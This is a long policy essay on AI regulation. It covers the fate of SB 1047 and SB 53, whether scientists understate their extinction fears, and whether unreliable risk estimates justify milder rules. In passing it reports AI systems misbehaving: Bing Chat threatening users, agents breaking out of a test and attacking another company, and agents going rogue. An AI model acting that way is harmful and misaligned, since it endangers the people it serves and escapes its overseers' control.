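California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, and modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to test these models for dangerous capabilities, send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports.

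The final text also forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. But developers judged that risk themselves, and no official had to approve a model before release.

### What the scientists told California

On 7 August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders. Their letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), calls the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They noted that it had no licensing regime, did not require permission to train or release a model, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and did not hold companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. "Relative to the scale of risks we are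 facing," they wrote, the bill was "remarkably light-touch". They called it a first step and said that state laws were indispensable because Congress was gridlocked.

The professors called the bill a minimum and gave a political reason for turning to a state, and both points support the feasibility explanation. But their list of missing powers also served to reassure legislators that the bill was moderate. Bengio (2024) made the same reassuring point a week later in *Fortune*, in reply to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill. The professors did not ask for the missing powers in their letter. A legislator who read only the letter would have learned that the bill was weak for the danger. To learn what would be strong enough, he would also have needed the 2023 paper in which Hinton, Bengio and Russell asked governments to be ready to license future models.

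The professors were less open about the danger itself. Their letter does not use the word "extinction", although Hinton had given his range of 10 to 20 percent two months earlier. They wrote about attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous weapons, autonomous AI agents and "other forms of catastrophic harm". A senator could have taken that to mean a severe cyberattack, and SB 1047 would have been a fairly strict law for that risk.

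Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig later endorsed a weaker California measure in warmer terms. In their letter *The merits of SB 813*, they called the bill, which proposes a voluntary scheme for independent AI assessment, "the most responsive, well-designed model yet". That praise could suggest that the signatories think a voluntary scheme is about right, whereas calling a bill the "bare minimum" could not.

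### The veto and the narrower law

California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and its Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

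This objection seems unlikely to have decided the matter. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. SB 1047's supporters blame lobbying. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander that relies on anonymous sources among those supporters, points to investors who had helped Newsom politically. The account is partisan, but it fits the votes better than the idea that the bill was too extreme for California. The Senate passed it with the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, and the Assembly was only five votes short of one.

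| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Official approval before release | No | No |
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 |

The comparison suggests that weakening a bill can get it passed, but other things had changed too. A year had gone by, and an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto had recommended transparency rules. SB 1047 had also been weakened in the legislature without winning over its main opponents. In August its sponsors replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, according to a comment on the forum post *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments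 but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), opponents convened by the technology trade association said that the bill's basic fault was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse, and that no amendment could fix this.

Dean Ball, the policy writer who later worked with Kokotajlo on transparency, suggested breaking SB 1047 into pieces (audits, whistleblower protection, transparency) and seeking agreement on one at a time. Alexander, who quotes Ball's remarks, doubted this would work. He wrote that the bill was already a compromise because supporters had watered it down, and that the industry had ignored their concessions.

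So far, events have favored Ball's side of that argument. Three states have since enacted some of those pieces, including the yearly audit in Illinois. Small laws also build up the auditors and records that a licensing agency would need. But none of the three states has banned the release of a dangerous model, the rule that would matter most to someone with a p(doom) of 15 percent. A strategy of small steps has to add that rule before developers can build such a model.

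Share prices offer some evidence of what the industry stood to lose. On the day before the veto, prediction markets put the chance that SB 1047 would become law at 33 percent, so the veto should have reversed about a third of any loss in share value that investors expected the law to cause. Alexander found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Investors in those companies apparently thought the bill would cost them almost nothing, though these share prices don't show what it would have cost start-ups. If the investors were right, the opposition was out of proportion to the bill's severity, and a stricter bill might have faced little more opposition.

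### The case against understatement

The accusation that people worried about AI hide what they want is older than the SB 1047 letter. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI start-up Conjecture, described their conversations about a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians. According to Leahy and Alfour, many of these people thought that stopping progress towards AGI would be good but was infeasible, so they would argue for what was feasible. They also thought they would lose credibility by calling for a stop, so they would be tactical and merely avoid outright lies.

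Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leaves other people with false beliefs, and they also think it fails as a strategy. When the two called for a halt, people told them they were a small minority, since better-known safety experts were praising companies' voluntary scaling policies far more loudly than they were saying that development should stop. Each expert who kept quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. The experts were deferring to the Overton window, the range of ideas that respectable people can discuss at a given time, and Leahy and Alfour argue that the experts' silence helped keep that range from changing.

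They accused Christiano of the "loudest silence". That was unfair, because he wrote a forum post on the merits of a global pause that same month, but he was much better known for promoting the voluntary policies.

Several people objected in the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. One pointed out that a campaigner for partial cuts in nuclear arsenals is not lying if he doesn't add that world peace would be better. That is a fair reply when everybody already knows what the campaigner ideally wants, but few legislators in 2023 knew what AI campaigners ideally wanted. Another commenter suggested that campaigners state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently pushing for.

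The commenter who raised nuclear weapons also denied that a halt was obviously right. They put p(doom) at 35 percent and guessed how much different policies would lower it, but warned that they had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Policy | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| An executive order in 2024 pausing the scaling up of models | 25% |
| A good regulator that reviews safety evidence | 5% |
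| An international halt of ten years or more, starting with chips | 3% |

On these numbers, the regulator achieves 30 of the 32 points that the international halt would. Someone who believes them gives up little by campaigning for a regulator, and has little to admit about wanting a stronger policy. The guesses probably overstate the benefit of both of the stronger policies, since a world whose governments managed to adopt either would be handling AI well in other ways too.

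Another commenter compared the dispute to climate change. They thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that warming was a real danger, but that pressing scientists to endorse shrinking the economy as the cure had hurt. This is an argument for being frank about the risk but reserved about the remedy. The four professors did the reverse in their letter to California.

People in the same discussion disagreed about what counts as a lie. One said that leaving out your more extreme beliefs is normal in politics, but that giving a falsely reassuring answer to a direct question is a lie. Another gave the example of a Senate hearing where a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and recommended audits and controls on the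 supply of computing power. The commenter thought this answer did not reflect what Matheny believed, while someone else thought it was an exaggeration to call "I don't know" a lie. Outsiders can't settle that, because a person can be very worried and still honestly not know. Answering "I don't know, but I think it could kill everyone" would have been just as honest about the uncertainty and more useful to the senator.

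### Soares's complaint about SB 1047

Nate Soares of MIRI applied the same criticism to SB 1047. While his friends were drafting the bill, he advised them to say openly that AI could cause extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it, but they did not. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) writes that politicians then mistook the bill for an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who warned against "artificial roadblocks" in the race with China, and JD Vance, who thought regulation would protect the established companies. Soares doesn't blame them for the misunderstanding. He asks why people who really believed everyone was going to die would propose a bill about annual reports, and argues that listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive.

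His description makes the bill sound weaker than it is, but the suspicion he describes is real. An audience that hears "10 to 20 percent" and then "publish a safety plan" may reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't believe the number.

Soares cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before its publication as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse the book, and five gave strong praise. He also describes a dinner in late 2024 where other guests cautiously suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. These stories are encouraging, but praising a book is much easier than voting for a ban. Soares says that members of Congress who praised the book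 privately would not yet do so in public.

A former staff member of the campaign group PauseAI writes in the comments that the group once tried to recruit people through milder concerns, such as copyright, expecting them to become concerned about extinction later. It got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI but gained no supporters. Transformer's more recent article *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, rally few people, and that popular anger at AI billionaires could build a much wider coalition.

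### How the bill's defenders replied

A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been weakened a little more. The endorsements for the book later made the friend question their sense of what people in Washington would accept. But the friend still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, because the success of blunt language in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

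A commenter who co-wrote a policy report, mostly in 2023, supports that caution. They describe strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction" and even "AGI". They say that by 2025 whole government offices took the subject seriously, whereas earlier they had been lucky to find one sympathetic person. If that is right, an understated bill was sensible in early 2024 but would be a mistake now.

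Another commenter, who knew people behind the bill, denied that they had been timid, saying they were quite willing to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced no such constraints. The commenter also asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it because it was stricter, since the companies and investors lobbying for a veto surely would not. Soares did not name anyone. He recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he admitted that this could be hindsight. Both therefore thought that a blunter bill would have had less chance of passing in 2024, but they disagreed about whether a better debate would have justified that.

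Strong demands can do harm by discrediting similar proposals that come later. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, who had interviewed people working on AI policy, described what insiders call "poisoning the well". Enthusiastic newcomers propose a licensing regime in Washington without knowing which committees or coalitions matter, and congressional staff dismiss them as fools. When an established think tank brings a similar proposal six months later, the staff have already decided the idea is foolish. The commenter believed the effect was real but worried that, to prevent it, experienced advocates were pressuring others to keep quiet.

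One reason for a milder demand is unrelated to political feasibility. A commenter on Soares's post who seems to put the risk nearer 25 than 90 percent would not just tell officials that AI development "should stop", because a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off. They compared this to the Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone and got something they had not wanted. Another commenter accepted the point but said that people who privately wish everyone would stop tend to tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without mentioning the wish.

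### Competition between companies and with China

A national law can bind every American company, but foreign developers are harder to regulate, and the law may achieve little if one of them builds the dangerous system. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI.

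An invented example shows when that worry should decide whether a country pauses. Suppose a government counts extinction as a loss of 100. If two countries race, the chance of extinction is 20 percent, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If one pauses alone, the other builds superintelligence more slowly, with a 15 percent chance of extinction. If both pause until the technology is safer, the chance falls to 5 percent. The table gives the expected loss for two views of how bad it would be to live under the rival's AI.

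| | If the rival's victory counts as 30 | If it counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 32 | 22 |
| Only this country pauses | 40.5 | 19.25 |
| Both pause | 5 | 5 |

A government that mainly fears its rival will refuse to pause alone, even if it believes there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies, but one that fears extinction far more will pause whatever the rival does. Both should strongly prefer a joint pause. Competition with China is therefore a good argument against a national ban and an equally good one for a treaty. Scientists who accept this argument have a reason to ask Washington for less, but no reason to omit a treaty from their demands.

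The example leaves out the temptation to cheat, which could be strong if winning brought great gains. A treaty would therefore need inspections like those in MIRI's draft. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that states overestimate those gains, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives to racing.

Competition with China is also a weak argument against mild rules. In their 2024 letter, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that SB 1047 was less restrictive than comparable Chinese and European rules. The bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters to Texas.

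The prospects for an agreement improved slightly in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments did not agree to any limits.

### What voters tell pollsters

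Politicians can hardly claim that voters would punish them for regulating AI. During the fight over SB 1047, opponents published a poll that Alexander mocks for its slanted wording. Supporters then agreed on neutral wording with an opponent, and in the resulting poll Californians backed the bill by 62 percent to 25, with majorities among both Democrats and Republicans.

National polls have found support for much stronger measures. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured the current fast development with little regulation. Almost three quarters wanted strong regulation, like that of the pharmaceutical industry. However, the Institute campaigns for a ban, and its wording made agreement easy. "Until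 it is proven safe" sounds like common sense, and the question did not mention China or possible delays to new medicines.

In a survey from the same year, Gallup did present a tradeoff. Respondents chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup didn't specify which rules, so the result isn't evidence of support for a ban, but it suggests that most Americans would accept some delay.

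These polls all predate the Hugging Face attack. They also measure what people prefer, not what they vote on. A legislator can ignore a view that 64 percent of voters hold if hardly any of them will switch parties over it, while a few investors who care a great deal can fund an opponent. Supporters of SB 1047 explain its defeat in roughly this way. Scientists who judged a strict law infeasible in 2024 may have been right about legislators and donors but wrong about the public.

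### Did demands grow in 2026?

If feasibility had been holding scientists back, they should have asked for more once stronger rules were commonly discussed in Washington, and many did. After the summer's incidents, Amodei called for a slowdown, Christiano and Irving for a pause, and Bengio, by one reporter's account, for a halt to building ever more capable AI. OpenAI asked for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

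This test is hard to interpret because the incidents made strong rules easier to discuss and also gave new evidence of danger. A scientist who had never considered politics might still have asked for more after the Hugging Face attack. Christiano and Irving based their case for a pause on the technology, not on what had become politically possible. Only Amodei has said plainly that politics had limited his earlier requests.

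The chance of passing a strict federal law also rose much less than the volume of discussion. By 14 September Trump had rejected new limits, saying the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

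On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI safety, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. That makes it weaker than the three state transparency laws, which at least carry fines.

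The accord is a fair guide to what Trump would accept that autumn. A scientist who limited their demands to what could pass would have asked for something similar. Bengio, Christiano and Irving asked for far more, and Amodei proposed a power to stop training two months after his own company signed the accord. By then Democrats were about to take control of Congress, which improved his chances, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

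The timing of the ban demand also counts against the feasibility explanation. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, months after Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI and nine months before the Hugging Face attack. No government was close to adopting such a ban. If the three had been limiting their demands to what was politically feasible, they had little reason to stop doing so then.

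Hinton's interviews in the autumn of 2026 fit the explanation better. He said the FDA comparison had worked best with lawmakers, which suggests that he was choosing his words for their effect. He had good reason to, since a senator who accepts an agency that can keep a chatbot off the market has accepted most of what licensing requires.

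## Does uncertainty about the probability justify milder demands?

Scientists may also ask for less because they do not trust their own estimates. Hinton has called such estimates a wild guess, and Amodei's other reason for starting with disclosure was that nobody knew what form the dangers would take. A government that banned a technology based on a guess could give up large benefits without preventing any harm.

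### The case against using the estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a probability should not guide policy unless evidence supports it. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing on earth within ten years, they write, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and they argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

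Past cases help us estimate an event's probability only if they resemble it. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20 percent depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro, a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency, and the estimate depended more on that choice. For the risk from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

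Theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases if people understand the system well enough. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some predict how much computing human-level AI will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation and gives no information about loss of control.

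That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another.

| Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

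Few participants changed their minds. One of their written reasons was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they think an expert's hunch based on it is no more credible than anyone else's.

A track record can't show whom to trust either. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Their scores would be so close that proving the first forecaster better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. This argument is weaker against Hinton, whose figure is higher. By the same rough formula, it would take 10,000 forecasts under the first rule, or a million under the second, to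 identify a forecaster who never reported less than 10 percent. But even a perfect record of forecasting elections would not show that someone can judge superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. A belief that AI can change the world draws people into AI research, and worry about extinction may draw people into forecasting. One scoring rule imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so anyone unsure about a small risk is better off reporting the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, and say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers.

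Their political argument depends on that burden of proof. A liberal democracy owes people a justification for limiting their freedom, and a belief that reasonable people can reject does not justify such limits. The duty is heavier when a rule's burdens are large and fall on some people more than others. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would mainly hurt the companies and individuals who benefit from open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do more good than harm even if the extinction risk is negligible. Most transparency rules could meet that standard, but a ban on superintelligence would not.

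### Huang's attack and Hinton's bus

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a blunter version of this argument on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast on 23 September 2026. Asked about Hinton's estimate, he said it was "not grounded on science" and that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He thought such predictions did harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college, as Scribner reports in *Enough predictions* (2026). He also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, according to Dina's *'Don't ship the product'* (2026).

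Hinton's advice about radiologists was wrong, which is a fair reason to doubt his sense of how quickly AI will replace people, but it is little evidence about whether superintelligence would be controllable. He can also point to a success. He told the Guardian that only a few years earlier people had thought it was science fiction that AI agents could go rogue and communicate with one another, "and it's all happened" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). One failure and one success are too few to show whether his predictions are reliable.

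In the same interview, published on 13 October, Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that there would be no second chance if AI took over, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

The comparison works well against the idea that a 10 percent risk is small enough to ignore. It assumes the figure that Huang disputes, but Hinton hardly needs it. If a mechanic said that nobody had ever tested the brakes on this type of bus and that experts' guesses ranged from almost perfectly safe to almost certain to crash, most passengers would still wait for another one, because they would lose little by waiting. A passenger on the way to hospital might reasonably get on, which is close to Bostrom's argument about surgery. The comparison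 therefore supports delay when waiting does little harm, but it doesn't settle how much benefit would justify the ride.

Huang's position has the same weakness that he finds in Hinton's. He has said there is virtually no chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2030, according to Geo TV's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). That estimate also has no past cases or tested theory to support it. Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and suggested that Nvidia had a commercial interest in fast development. Nvidia does have that interest because it sells the chips, but this does not make Huang wrong.

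### An unreliable number is not a low one

The same reply applies to part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue this later. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they should not also have to help if the risk is high.

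A government's decisions imply a probability of extinction even if it refuses to name one. Suppose a rule would halve the risk of extinction and cost $20,000 a person. At the US government's official value of a life, the rule is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.4 percent. A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.4 percent.

The range of estimates also matters less than it seems, because a legislator could side with the superforecasters against the AI experts and still find that neither standard of proportion supports doing nothing. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100 is roughly one in 20,000 a year, nearly 5,000 times the limit Russell proposes. Removing a tenth of that 0.38 percent would be worth $3,800 a person. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even 0.38 percent may be far too high, and if the total risk were one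 in a million, they would be right to call almost any costly rule a waste. But relying on a figure that low requires great confidence, and their own argument gives no grounds for it.

Their principle about liberty also applies to developers. A company that builds superintelligence exposes eight billion people to whatever risk it carries, based on the company's own contested belief that the risk is acceptable. Reasonable people can reject that belief too, so the principle doesn't require a government to side with the developer. The government has to decide which side must justify itself, and for medicines it usually requires the company to do so. The alien example does show that a claim of danger needs more than a number behind it. Opponents of superintelligence can describe how training might produce goals that nobody intended, and they can now cite agents that broke out of a test and attacked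 another company. Neither establishes a probability, but a legislator can explain both to the public.

The cost-benefit formula depends on how much a rule lowers the risk, so a government needs to know what would happen without the rule, as another of the essay's readers pointed out. This is easy to predict for an asteroid, which stays on its path if nobody intervenes. But AI companies already try to make their models controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions, and nobody can say exactly how much safety work would happen without a law. This uncertainty affects every rule, including mild ones, so a scientist who cites it against licensing should apply it to disclosure as well.

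### Why a wide range can still mean 15 percent

Suppose a legislator finds two accounts of AI equally convincing. One implies a 0.1 percent risk of extinction and the other 30 percent. Because she does not know which is true, her overall probability is the average of the two, about 15 percent, even though both accounts rule that figure out. In 2,000 worlds like hers, with the first account true in half of them and the second in the other half, extinction would follow in about one of the first thousand and 300 of the second. That is about as many extinctions as if every world faced a 15 percent risk.

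People tend to guess a figure lower than the average. Between 0.1 and 30 percent, 1.7 percent feels like the middle because it is about 17 times the lower figure and a seventeenth of the higher one. The median can be even further from the average. If she gave the reassuring account a weight of 60 percent, her median would be 0.1 percent, while her average would still be 12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward uncertain forecasters for reporting an average when the median might better describe what they believe. That is useful for interpreting published figures, but the expected number of deaths depends on the average.

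The average depends almost entirely on how much weight the legislator gives the frightening account. If she gives it 10 percent, the average falls to about 3 percent, and if she gives it 1 percent, to about 0.4 percent. No data determine the weights, so the critics can repeat their objection here. They also warn against Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. By the same logic, someone who counts every person who might ever live could make any speculative danger outweigh everything else. The legislator's reasoning is different because she counts only people alive today and thinks the frightening account has a substantial chance of being right.

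### When waiting for evidence is worth it

By expected value, then, she should act as if the risk were 15 percent, unless she can wait and learn which account is correct. To see how much that exception matters, suppose she counts extinction as a loss of 100, and a strict rule would remove two thirds of the risk but cause a loss of 6 by delaying benefits. The table gives the expected loss for these invented numbers.

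| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strict rule | 0.1 | 30 | 15.05 |
| Strict rule now | 6.03 | 16 | 11.02 |
| Disclosure first, then the strict rule only if the risk is 30% | 0.1 | 16 | 8.05 |

If she had to decide once and for all, she should choose the strict rule. But if two years of disclosure would reveal the truth, she should begin with disclosure, because she then adopts the strict rule only if she needs it. Amodei reasoned similarly in his 2025 plan. This is a much better argument for a mild demand than the claim that an uncertain risk deserves a weak rule, and someone with a p(doom) of 15 percent can accept it.

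The last row assumes that no catastrophe happens during the two years. Extinction cannot be undone, and the strict rule would have reduced the danger during that time, while disclosure did not. In this example, acting now is better if more than about 30 percent of the danger falls within those two years. Someone who thinks, as Christiano does, that AI could escape control within three years has much less reason to wait than someone who expects it in thirty.

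Waiting also helps the legislator only if she could learn something that would change her decision. Suppose warning signs never appear if the risk is low, and appear only half the time if it is high. If she sees none, there is still a one in three chance that the risk is high. Her estimate falls to about 10 percent, which still justifies the strict rule. She would impose the rule whatever she saw, so waiting two years would not help her. On these numbers, warning signs would have to appear at least 58 percent of the time when the risk is high for their absence to change her decision.

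A ban can also outlast the reasons for it. The officials who enforce it have jobs to protect, and voters may go on fearing a technology after the evidence has changed. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the legal ban that followed is still in force. Many Austrians would say the ban was right, so the case doesn't prove it was a mistake.

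If a mistaken ban lasted long enough to cause a loss of 12 instead of 6, the average loss from a strict rule now would rise from 11 to 14. Waiting would then be better unless at least about 60 percent of the danger fell within the two years. This counts more against the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar proposed than against the conditional one in the Statement on Superintelligence. A later legislature can repeal a ban, but that would not undo deaths caused by delayed treatments.

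### Precautionary reasoning

All these calculations use probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless. Precautionary reasoning relies on them less. Its mild form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under a stricter form, nobody may begin a potentially catastrophic activity until they have shown that it is safe. Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle in his 2024 essay, and Russell's rule that developers must prove their systems safe follows the stricter form.

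One way to make the idea precise is to choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst result is a loss of 30 without a strict rule and a loss of 16 with one imposed now. A legislator using this method would therefore choose the strict rule, without having to estimate how likely the frightening account is.

Under this approach, deeper uncertainty supports stricter rules. Suppose a developer is 99.9 percent sure that its safety argument is sound, and the risk is 10 percent if the argument is unsound. The overall risk is then at least one in 10,000, however small the risk would be if the argument held. If the risk all fell within one year, it would be 10,000 times Russell's limit. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's general point that the chance of error in a risk assessment often matters more than the assessment itself. They add that no model can estimate the probability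 that it is itself wrong. They see this as a reason to distrust forecasts, but a regulator with a strict limit would refuse permission because of it.

Doubt should lower some people's estimates, however. Someone whose best guess is 0.1 percent should raise it if they admit they may have misunderstood the problem, but Yudkowsky, who says over 95 percent, should lower his. If he gave equal weight to the view that the risk is 1 percent, his average would be about 48 percent. He would then have less reason to accept a risk of nuclear war to enforce a halt, but still ample reason to want a halt.

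The usual objection to precaution is that it can forbid everything, because almost any new technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and so could not developing it. If humanity halted AI and then suffered a plague that AI could have stopped, the ban would have led to the worst outcome. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor, in their book *AI Snake Oil*, reject the precautionary principle and recommend that policymakers avoid commitments based on speculative estimates. To answer the objection, a defender of precaution needs a test of which dangers to take seriously, such as whether they have a plausible mechanism and would cause irreversible harm. Applying this test still requires judging how plausible the mechanism is, so precaution reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it.

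### Rules that produce evidence

David Krueger, whose published estimate of the probability of doom is 75 percent, co-wrote that 2025 paper with Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue mainly for laws that help governments identify and study the risks. So a scientist can ask for transparency while believing that disaster is likely.

The paper responds to politicians and academics who want strong evidence of harm before passing strong laws. Gavin Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, and members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable. But they argue that governments make it harder to get when they demand too much of it before requiring any disclosure.

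They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults a demographic group, but they find it harder to detect the subtle associations that remain after a developer has trained the insults away.

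Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes are only weak evidence of safety. A shuttle with a 28 percent chance of failing on each flight would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing nine in a row.

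The industry that regulation would affect also funds much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985. They report that five of the seventeen people who wrote one prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed their ties to AI businesses. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check the appeal carefully, but they don't refute it. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

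The paper sets out 15 goals for regulators, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules require companies to document what they do. Because a court can later demand those documents, companies have a reason to look for dangers before someone else finds them. Casper and colleagues found that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States had substantial room to adopt more of these measures.

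Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this list, since the measures would be useful even if the extinction risk were negligible. They disagree with Krueger mainly about what companies should be allowed to do while evidence is being gathered. Krueger's later campaign against the race to superintelligence suggests he did not regard laws for gathering evidence as a substitute for stopping.

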